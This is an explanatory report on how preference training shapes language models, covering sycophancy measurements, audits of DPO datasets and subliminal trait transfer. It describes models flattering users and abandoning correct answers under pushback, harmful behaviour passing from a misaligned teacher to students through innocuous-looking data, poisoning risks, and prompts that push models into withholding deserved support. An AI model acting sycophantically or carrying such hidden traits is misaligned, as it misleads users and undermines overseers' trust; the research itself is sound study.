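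Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also found that sycophancy begins before DPO. After a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models they could test mostly kept their answers. Tülu 3 changed its answer most often after SFT and less often after DPO, whereas OLMo 2 changed its answer more often after each stage.

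These results don't contradict OpenAI's diagnosis. OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o was worse than the last, and its new reward came from users rating replies in their own conversations. The open models are much smaller and learned from ready-made preference datasets. Yang and colleagues also point out that commercial models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had been through preference training themselves, so the open models may have learned some of their sycophancy from that data. This gives the shop a reason to measure sycophancy in the SFT model too, because if that model already agrees with mistaken customers, clean preference pairs may not be enough to correct it.

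### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of hallucination, deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to improve its offline and A/B tests, measure more closely how well models follow the Model Spec, and in some cases let volunteers try models early. It said it would explain the known limitations of even subtle updates.

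Outside experts told Fortune (2025) on 1 May that there was no easy fix and that the whole industry had the problem. OpenAI published the first figures on sycophancy in August, when it released GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring the model's replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the fast version of GPT-5 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent in the fast version's replies than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paying users.

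This is a large improvement, and the measurement on real traffic makes it more convincing. But OpenAI ran both tests itself and doesn't say how much their scoring method differed from the one it used as a reward. If the two methods were similar, the tests would miss whatever the reward missed, as the A/B test did in April.

Independent results are consistent with this, though less dramatic. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT running GPT-5 flattered less and pushed back more than ChatGPT running GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The paper also compared its October tests of GPT-5 through the programming interface with another group's tests from August, and found that the pattern of good and bad behaviour had reversed. A provider's test results may therefore soon be out of date, even if the model's name stays the same.

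That autumn, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, and reported that an update on 3 October had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. But OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

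### Measurements in 2026

The fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5 does not seem to be part of a steady decline across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) put questions about personal decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, up to GPT-5.6, and counted the arguments for and against what the user was inclined to do. It found no trend towards more sycophancy over time, and no significant trend in flattery or agreement. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score for Google's models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

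Sycophancy also varies with the subject. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison).

Pushing a model too hard against sycophancy also causes errors. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that put accuracy first. The second prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight, but the models also became more likely to withhold support that the user deserved. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on such cases rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. The shop's regression suite therefore needs both customers who are wrong and customers who are right. For example, the model should correct a customer who insists that a 40-day-old mixer still qualifies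 for a refund, and agree with one who insists that a cracked bowl counts as a fault.

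## What audits of preference data found, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery partly to users' ratings, which nobody outside the company could examine. Anyone can download an open preference dataset, however, and several research groups audited such datasets between October 2025 and September 2026. In four popular ones, 20 to 30% of the labels conflicted with a reward model's scores. In another, voters regularly marked chatbots down for refusing toxic requests. Some annotators gave the same answer very different scores on different occasions. The researchers also tried several repairs, but none measured whether a chatbot trained on the repaired data refuses harmful requests.

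### Four reasons a label can mislead

Suppose an employee at the kitchen shop has marked answer A as better than answer B, and the owner finds this odd. The employee may have misread the returns policy, in which case the label is wrong and she would change it if asked. She may have chosen A for its tidy bullet points, although B's advice was better. She may really prefer short replies, while a colleague who wants full explanations would choose B. Or the two answers may be near-identical ways of saying "you're welcome", so that she had no preference and might pick the other tomorrow.

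The shop should correct the mistake, discount the bullet points, decide what to do about the two colleagues, and probably throw away the last pair. But the file contains the same record in each case, with A chosen and B rejected. DPO treats every record as evidence that A is the better answer, allowing only for random noise.

Random labelling mistakes mostly make training weaker. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, and the model has learned to rank the answers correctly with a margin of 1.1. DPO gives more weight to pairs where the model's ranking disagrees with the label, so each mislabelled pair has a weight of about 0.75 and each correctly labelled pair about 0.25. There are three times as many correctly labelled pairs, so the two effects cancel and the margin stops growing. A model that goes through the data several times may also memorise individual mistakes.

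Labels based on a surface feature don't cancel out, because they all bias the model in the same direction. If the staff reliably favour bullet points, DPO makes bullet points more likely everywhere, even in a one-line reply about opening hours.

When staff genuinely disagree, DPO can train a model to produce the kind of reply a modest majority prefers almost every time. Suppose 60% of the staff prefer short replies, 40% prefer long ones, and the SFT model writes each kind half the time. The reward difference that best fits these preferences is log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. With a beta of 0.1, the best model multiplies the odds of a short reply by about 58 and writes short replies 98% of the time. With a beta of 0.5, it would write them 69% of the time, much closer to the 60% of staff who prefer them.

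People without an opinion often respond to some cue in the question, such as its wording or which answer came first, and the model can then learn that cue. Choices that reflect no preference would do little harm if they were random.

### Who chose the answers

Little is public about the people who label data for the leading models. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce most of this data, usually through specialist vendors. Buyers and vendors agree on detailed instructions that set priorities and cover awkward cases. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT are a well-known published example. Buyers expect to discard more data from early batches than from later ones because of quality problems. As of 2026, no developer had released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

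The public datasets are better documented, and their labels come from very different places.

| Dataset | Who or what made the choice | Task or rule |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website that compares chatbots | Choose the better of two answers to their own question, or declare a tie |
| HH-RLHF | Labellers for Anthropic | Talk to a model and choose between two answers |
| PRISM and Community Alignment | Recruited annotators | Start conversations about values, then give feedback on the answers |
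| HelpSteer2 | More than 1,000 human annotators | Score answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Upvote comments, with the more popular comment counted as chosen |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Score answers against written criteria |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | No annotator | Working code is chosen, and a copy with deliberate bugs is rejected |

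A developer who trains a customer service model on votes from LMArena or Reddit is using them for a purpose the voters did not have in mind. An LMArena visitor who wants to see how far a chatbot will go has no reason to reward a refusal, and a Reddit user may reasonably upvote a joke that would be useless as advice.

### Labels that a reward model disputed

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (November 2025) compared five open DPO datasets: the Tülu 3 mix of 272,898 pairs, a smaller mix called ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs. They scored both answers in every pair with a reward model called FsfairX. In the first four datasets, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in the code dataset, probably because a missing function or a syntax error is easier to recognise than a slightly worse explanation.

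The 20 to 30% of labels that conflict with the reward model's scores can't all be counted as errors, because the reward model makes mistakes too. It is also less independent than the researchers suggest, since its training data included UltraFeedback, and the Tülu 3 mix also contains UltraFeedback pairs. Many of the pairs in conflict may be near-ties. GPT-4 sometimes gave both UltraFeedback answers the same score, so the choice between them was arbitrary, and in HelpSteer2 the differences in reward cluster around zero. Djuhera and colleagues also tried a second reward model on two of the datasets and got a similar spread of score differences. This supports the general pattern, but two models can produce similar spreads even if their scores conflict with the labels on different pairs.

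The researchers then built a filtered mix called UltraMix from all five datasets. They kept pairs with a clear prompt and a chosen answer that scored fairly high and higher than the rejected one, and removed duplicates, which left 170,000 pairs. They later added 20,000 more, mostly to restore mathematics, coding and instruction-following examples. The final version is 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 mix, which had been the best of the original datasets. The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks.

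| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 mix | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

UltraMix also had the best average score on six other models. But removing disputed labels may account for only part of the gain. The 170,000-pair version already excluded them, and it improved the Llama model by just 0.2 points over the Tülu 3 mix. Most of that model's improvement came with the extra 20,000 pairs, which the researchers selected by subject.

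Djuhera and colleagues ran a cleaner test on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset. When they dropped pairs in which the reward model scored the rejected response above the preferred one, the average rose by 0.72 points for Llama and 0.37 for Qwen. When they kept only pairs with a large gap between the two scores, the average fell by 1.08 points for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Getting the order right seems to help a little, but keeping only pairs with an obvious winner can remove useful examples.

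The 14 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, common sense, following instructions, mathematics and code, but none tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The closest to safety is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The researchers labelled each prompt for safety but did not treat those labels as one of their main signals.

This gap matters because the filter could delete good safety examples. Suppose one of the shop's pairs labels a refusal as better than instructions for defeating the pressure cooker's lid lock. If the reward model scores the instructions higher for helpfulness, the filter deletes the pair as a labelling error. The benchmark average could rise while the dataset lost some of its best safety examples. Nobody has reported whether this happened with UltraMix, so a team that adopts the mix should check.

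### What makes an answer win

A reward model can predict which answer people will choose, but it doesn't show why. Researchers usually test features they already suspect, such as length or politeness, so they may miss others. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, October 2025) presented a way to find features automatically, including ones researchers hadn't suspected.

Their method turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct this difference from a set of 32 features. It can use only about four of them for a typical pair, so each feature tends to capture a difference that recurs across the dataset.

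At this point a feature is just a number, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the description doesn't match it well enough. Finally, they estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

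On average, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the votes. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their votes, and about 60% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about factual errors. The features are correlated with the votes but may not have caused them, although a model can learn the correlation either way.

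They applied the method to seven datasets, including LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM and the Tülu 3 mix. Some of the effects were large.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual content | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
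| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The strongest effect in LMArena was voters' dislike of refusals. When the researchers read the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, they found that the chatbots had correctly refused toxic requests rather than harmless questions. Voters overwhelmingly chose the other answer, which often contained unsafe material. The dislike of answers that avoided sexual content persisted after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so irritation at being refused can't fully explain this dislike.

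HH-RLHF annotators, by contrast, preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix several datasets to get more training pairs. If the shop combined these two, some pairs would teach its model to explain the lid lock and others would teach it to refuse, and the model's behaviour might depend on which dataset was larger.

The sustainability result suggests that such features can mislead if read too literally. In the examples, sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the votes, because about 75% of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on these votes might still learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant, such as when a customer asks which pan will last longest.

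A dataset can also lack the comparison a developer needs. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model asked for four answers with diverse values. PRISM's answers differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question, while Community Alignment's differ more in content. If both of the shop's candidate replies always ask for the order number, its staff can't express a preference about asking for it. The shop could find this out before paying anyone to label the pairs, because the first part of the method doesn't use the votes.

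### What the 37% improvement measures

Movva and colleagues also tried to repair the LMArena data. They took the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the labels, so that the refusal became the chosen answer. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B on the changed data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Swapping 1,000 pairs raised its accuracy on the safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its results on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

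The paper's abstract reports this as a safety gain of 37%, meaning 37 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy here is how often a reward model recognises the better answer to a safety question. It doesn't measure refusals or attack success, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the corrected labels. The original reward model scored far below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it had evidently learned to favour unsafe answers. The corrected model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

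The result is still useful because the refusal feature led the researchers to a small set of labels that did a lot of damage, and correcting them took little effort. A team that used the corrected reward model to build DPO pairs would probably get safer ones, though nobody has measured by how much. The team would also need to test harmless requests, because swapping labels when an answer is a refusal could teach a model to refuse too often. It might then refuse questions the shop wants answered, such as how to let the steam out safely.

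LMArena also uses these votes to rank chatbots. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the corrected labels, the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who chose a model using the original rankings would have been selecting partly for willingness to answer toxic requests.

### Ratings without a settled preference

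In April 2026, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues raised the more basic objection, in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that raters may not hold the preferences they report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person may give an unrelated answer a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues call these answers non-attitudes. They distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and from measurement artefacts, such as errors caused by a rater misunderstanding the task.

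To find inconsistent ratings, the researchers needed cases in which one person had rated the same thing twice, which most preference datasets lack. They searched PRISM, where people rate answers, and PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of requests, for identical or very similar items rated by the same person. Both datasets use a 100-point scale, and the researchers counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found inconsistent ratings in 20% of the matches in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

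In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were the same. The researchers classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored an ordinary greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 57% figure applies only to these inconsistent cases, not to all ratings.

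Wording affected harm ratings even for serious requests. One annotator gave the maximum harm score to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This part of the study is small, with 100 annotators and three pairs of equivalent requests.

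In PluriHarms, such inconsistency did not average out the way pure noise tends to. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The scale may explain some of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But a developer who used these ratings to decide which requests a model should refuse would get noticeably different rules depending on whose answers counted.

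Neither dataset consists of DPO pairs, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier than giving a score. People probably have stable views when one answer is plainly better. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. They found no simple way to screen annotators in advance, since age, politics and the other traits they tested explained almost none of the inconsistency.

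The audits' findings suggest repeating a small number of items as an easy check. The shop could show its staff fifty pairs again a few weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order. If the staff picked the other answer in a third of the pairs about tone but in almost none about refunds, the shop would know to trust the refund labels more than the tone labels.

### Correcting a bias that annotators share

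In September 2026, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proposed changing the loss instead of the data. A developer names a feature that should not influence the result, such as length or formatting, and the method estimates how strongly the annotators favour it. The loss for one pair becomes

loss = −log σ(margin + θ × d)

where θ is the estimated bias. The value of d is 1 if only the chosen answer has the feature, −1 if only the rejected answer has it, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts θ along with the model's weights, and the developer can use one value for everyone or a separate one for each annotator.

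Suppose the shop's staff favour bulleted replies with a θ of 0.8. When a bulleted reply beats a plain one, the bias accounts for part of the win, so at a margin of zero the pair gets a weight of 0.31 instead of DPO's usual 0.5. When a plain reply wins despite the bias, the pair's weight rises to 0.69. If both replies have bullets, or neither does, the weight is the same as in DPO.

The researchers first tested this on a bias they had planted. They signed every UltraFeedback answer with a first name that readers associate with a particular gender and race, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour some names. A small Qwen model signed with a woman's name 50% of the time before preference training, 96% after DPO and 55% after BA-DPO. Across two models and both kinds of bias, the shift was 81 to 95% smaller with BA-DPO than with DPO.

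The next experiment used MultiPref, a dataset of real choices with 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. The table gives the average length in tokens of the trained models' answers, using one shared value of θ.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 344 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length. Longer answers are sometimes better, so it isn't clear that it should have removed more. The researchers therefore checked whether each model still predicted the annotators' votes better when the two answers differed in length. DPO's accuracy was 12.6 percentage points higher on such pairs for the small model and 9.5 points higher for the larger one. BA-DPO reduced these gaps to 1.9 and 3.4 points. R-DPO, an older method with a fixed penalty on length, removed 77 to 89% of the extra tokens but overcorrected, so the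 models began to favour short answers.

The result for formatting was weaker. The annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as they favoured length, but DPO hardly changed how often the models used it, so BA-DPO had little to correct in the answers themselves.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't separate a shared bias from real quality. If every annotator prefers long answers, they may all be biased or the long answers may be better, and both explanations predict the same votes. They conclude that the developer has to decide whether to treat the preference as a bias. By default, their method keeps the preferred feature about as common as it was in the reference model, but a developer can also set a target, such as using men's and women's names equally often.

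The default also keeps any bias the reference model already has. The reference models in these experiments were trained with SFT on the answers that most annotators chose, so they may have started out too long-winded.

BA-DPO can only correct features that someone has named and a program can detect. When the researchers declared only one of the two planted biases, the other stayed in the model. The features that Movva and colleagues' method finds would be natural candidates to declare. A developer might also try declaring refusals as a feature to offset the bias in LMArena votes, but a single value of θ would treat all refusals alike, whether or not they suited the request. Nobody has yet tested BA-DPO on safety.

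### Filtering by agreement

Another approach is to keep only the examples on which several evaluators agree, because agreement should remove both careless mistakes and arbitrary choices. In July 2026, Yao, Li and colleagues tested an extreme version called DMAPO in *Less Data, Better Alignment*.

Mistral-7B wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3-8B scored every answer out of 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract a small penalty. An answer counted as good only if all three scores were at least 7, and as bad only if all three were at most 4, with a further limit on how much the scores could vary. Of the 54,236 answers, 1,871 (about 3.4%) passed.

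The researchers trained mainly with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that uses single answers marked good or bad. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by GPT-4o.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Examples | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | – | 7.41 |
| DPO on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs | 10,000 pairs | 7.08 |
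| DPO on filtered pairs | 742 pairs | 7.35 |
| KTO on a random sample of the answers | 1,871 answers | 7.10 |
| KTO on filtered answers | 1,871 answers | 7.50 |

Training on the filtered data clearly gave better results than training on a random sample of the same size. With DPO, however, the filter mostly avoided harm, and the model trained on 742 filtered pairs still scored slightly below the original. The comparison with ordinary UltraFeedback pairs is less direct, because other models wrote the answers in those pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, even the KTO version scored slightly lower than the original model (7.80 against 7.85). Mistral's score for mathematics fell from 6.45 to 5.70, possibly because the conciseness evaluator penalised long derivations. There was no safety test.

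The evaluators were copies of one Qwen model with different instructions, so they are likely to share many blind spots, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent evaluators. When the researchers used other models as evaluators, 71 to 75% of the selected answers were the same and the MT-Bench scores hardly changed. This makes the result less likely to depend on a quirk of Qwen, but different models can still share a bias. Yao and colleagues warn that filtering may amplify such biases by turning them into confident labels.

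Checks for disagreement can miss biases that annotators share. LMArena's voters overwhelmingly preferred unsafe answers to correct refusals. If five of them had voted on each of those pairs, many of the pairs would probably have passed a test of agreement, while more contested and perhaps more informative ones would have failed. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, a method designed to handle disagreement between groups of annotators removed only 4 to 18% of the shift, because the groups shared most of the bias.

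The other objection is that filtering can erase a minority's preferences. In Community Alignment, annotators strongly preferred lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Suppose the shop's customers divide in the same way, five of them vote on each pair, and the shop keeps only unanimous results. It would lose about 63% of its pairs. In the remaining pairs, lists would beat paragraphs about 2,000 to 1, so the training data would contain almost no evidence that anyone prefers paragraphs.

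Ignoring a minority's preferences matters little when the disagreement is about formatting, and the shop could let customers choose. Movva and colleagues found that learning an annotator's taste in formatting from up to 16 conversations slightly improved predictions of that person's later votes, without adjusting for politics or other sensitive views. When the disagreement is about harm or offence, the minority may include the people a reply would hurt, and a filter that deletes contested pairs would remove the cases that need discussion.

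Ghafouri and colleagues' work suggests that checking whether each person repeats their own choices is a better test than checking whether people agree with each other. If two staff members disagree and each repeats their original choice a month later, the shop has found a real difference of opinion and has to decide which policy it wants. If either of them switches, that person's original vote was weak evidence. Most public datasets can't support this check because they don't identify annotators or repeat any questions. The shop can support it in its own file by adding a column for annotator IDs and spending an afternoon repeating comparisons.

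## Traits passed on through data that looks harmless, 2025 to 2026

The audits of preference data looked for features that people can see once someone points them out, such as a refusal or a bulleted list. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model can also pick up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to the trait. Other researchers have since found related effects in preference data, including the data that Ai2 used for an Olmo 3 model.

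### Owls in number sequences

The main experiment uses two copies of the same model. The researchers tell one copy, the teacher, that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that isn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, according to the version published in Nature (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*). Training on numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loves owls had no such effect.

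Harmful traits can transfer too. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it behave badly on many other subjects. They then removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or antisocial answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. In another test, the same teacher solved school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of bad behaviour. A student trained on these solutions gave harmful or antisocial answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

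Models don't seem to pick up the trait by reading the numbers. When Cloud and colleagues put the same data in a model's prompt instead of training on it, the model's preferences didn't change. Transfer also generally failed between models with different base models. The researchers proved a related result for a teacher that starts as a copy of the student and takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output, on any subject, its weights almost always move partly in the same direction as the teacher's. The proof fits the owl experiment only loosely, because an instruction changed that teacher's behaviour without changing its weights.

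The kitchen shop would have the most reason to worry if its current assistant wrote the next one's training data, because both would probably come from the same base model.

### A judge told to love cats

A preference label contains much less information than an answer, since it records only which answer won. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge model's choices could still pass on a trait. An ordinary copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote up to five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy, told that it loved cats, judged them and picked the best and the worst. The researchers then trained the first copy on those choices. The first copy had not been told to love cats, so it could pick up the trait only through the judge's choices.

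The researchers trained one student on the judge's labels and another with the labels swapped, so that the sequence the judge rated worst became the chosen one. Both students then answered multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal, and the researchers measured the probability each assigned to the cat. The total effect is the first student's probability minus the second's. If training on numbers changed these probabilities for an unrelated reason, it should have changed both, so the subtraction would remove most of that change. The researchers repeated the experiment with lions and pandas.

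| Judge's favourite | SFT | DPO | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 13.34 | 6.57 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 13.24 | 12.13 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.36 | 4.48 |

The paper's tables don't state a unit, so the figures are mainly useful for comparison. DPO had a much larger effect than SFT for cats and lions, perhaps because it uses both sequences in a pair while SFT uses only one. But the DPO runs could use up to 30,000 examples and the SFT runs only 10,000, which may explain part of the difference. For pandas, DPO had no larger effect than SFT. The student with normal labels favoured pandas more than the student with swapped labels on 52% of the questions, about what chance would produce.

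The total effect is also larger than the change a developer would see, because a developer trains with the labels in only one direction. Compared with a control model trained on the choices of a judge with no favourite animal, DPO on the normal labels raised the score for cats by 5.47, and DPO on the swapped labels lowered it by 7.87.

In a second round, the trained students wrote new sequences and the researchers repeated the judging and training. With SFT, the total effect grew for all three animals, for example from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. With DPO, it shrank to 8.24 for cats, 9.58 for lions and 0.18 for pandas. Only the SFT figures support the claim in the paper's abstract that traits strengthen over repeated rounds.

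The experiment tested transfer under favourable conditions. The same 7-billion-parameter model served as judge and student, and the trait was a harmless preference for an animal. The researchers also inferred the judge's choices from the probabilities it gave to each sequence. When they asked it to name the better of two sequences, the effect was much weaker and sometimes reversed. With cats as the favourite, the student trained on the normal labels liked cats less than the other student on every question. A judge that had been trained to love the animal did better for lions and pandas, but not for cats.

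Part of this drop may come from there being fewer possible outcomes, since picking the best and worst of five sequences allows 20 and picking between two allows only two. A judge's choices can carry a trait unrelated to the data, but there is little evidence yet that an ordinary judge comparing two replies about a refund would pass one on this way.

### How small influences add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that a similar effect can occur without specially written data. They trained models on subsets of existing preference datasets, after removing pairs that were openly about the behaviour they were testing for. Depending on the subset, the trained model favoured a certain animal, took on the persona of an evil ruler, or answered in Spanish even though every pair was in English.

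Their explanation is that each pair nudges a model in many directions at once, including some unrelated to its subject. A chosen reply about a late parcel might be worded slightly more like a flattering model's reply. In most datasets these nudges largely cancel out. Suppose each of 10,000 pairs moves the shop's model one unit towards or away from flattery. If the directions are random, the total will usually be within 200 units of zero. If 55% of the pairs push towards flattery, the total will be about 1,000. An employee who read twenty of those pairs could not reliably detect the imbalance, even if she could tell which way each one pushed.

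Syla and Li (2026), in MIT lecture notes with the same title, add that training produces these effects by bringing out tendencies the model already had, not through encrypted messages.

The subsets also affected models from other families, which number sequences mostly fail to do. Aden-Ali and colleagues attribute this to different models representing text in similar ways. Ordinary text may also contain faint clues to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up work on another dataset of a teacher's answers to everyday instructions. A judge model had removed every answer that seemed to hint at the teacher's preference, but people and other judge models could often still identify the preference from the remaining answers.

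An attacker could exploit such weaknesses. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that checking each training stage's data separately can understate the combined risk.

### Sycophancy in the Olmo 3 pairs

The strongest evidence from a real pipeline concerns sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study could answer. They objected to each correct answer in 11 ways and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

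Ai2 generated almost half of its 260,000 preference pairs with the same two models it used for the Think models, taking the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on only these pairs, its rate of giving in reached 35%. When they reversed the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 combinations of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

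The pairs did not openly teach this behaviour. Only 4% of them had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. A judge model found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. In pairs where exactly one answer accepted a false premise, that answer was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. Anyone reading the data would reasonably have expected it to make the model less sycophantic.

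Filtering the pairs hardly helped. Blank and colleagues ranked them by how closely the difference between the two answers, as the network represents them, matched the change that DPO made to the model. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 best-matching pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but here removing 60,000 had little effect. The sycophancy seems to come from a slight tendency across most of the pairs, as in the flattery example. About 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full increase.

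The contrast between the answers mattered more than the chosen answers. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six related preference methods produced at least as much as DPO. Pairs that a judge selected from a large pool of models also had less than half the effect. Tülu 3, whose pairs came from such a pool, became slightly less sycophantic during DPO. When the researchers replaced the answers in its pairs with ones from the two Qwen models, its sycophancy rate more than doubled. They suggest using chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

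Blank and colleagues trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used one kind of test. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which used a different test of the same behaviour, found a rise of only 3.3 percentage points for an OLMo 3 model during DPO, so the size of the effect may depend heavily on how researchers measure it. The effect of reversing the labels is much harder to attribute to anything other than the labels, since the prompts and answers stayed the same.

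### The same data under different training settings

Whether a trait transfers also depends on the training method. Many developers save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional matrices, called an adapter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that traits transferred most strongly with medium-sized adapters and did not transfer when all the weights were trained. It concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA.

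In November 2026, Feng and colleagues corrected an earlier comparison of LoRA adapter sizes, which had used one learning rate for every size although small adapters need a higher one. With a suitable rate for each size, the smallest adapters picked up the teacher's trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model told to love cats, a student model named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest adapter and 3% of the time with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly, so LoRA can't be the only cause of the transfer.

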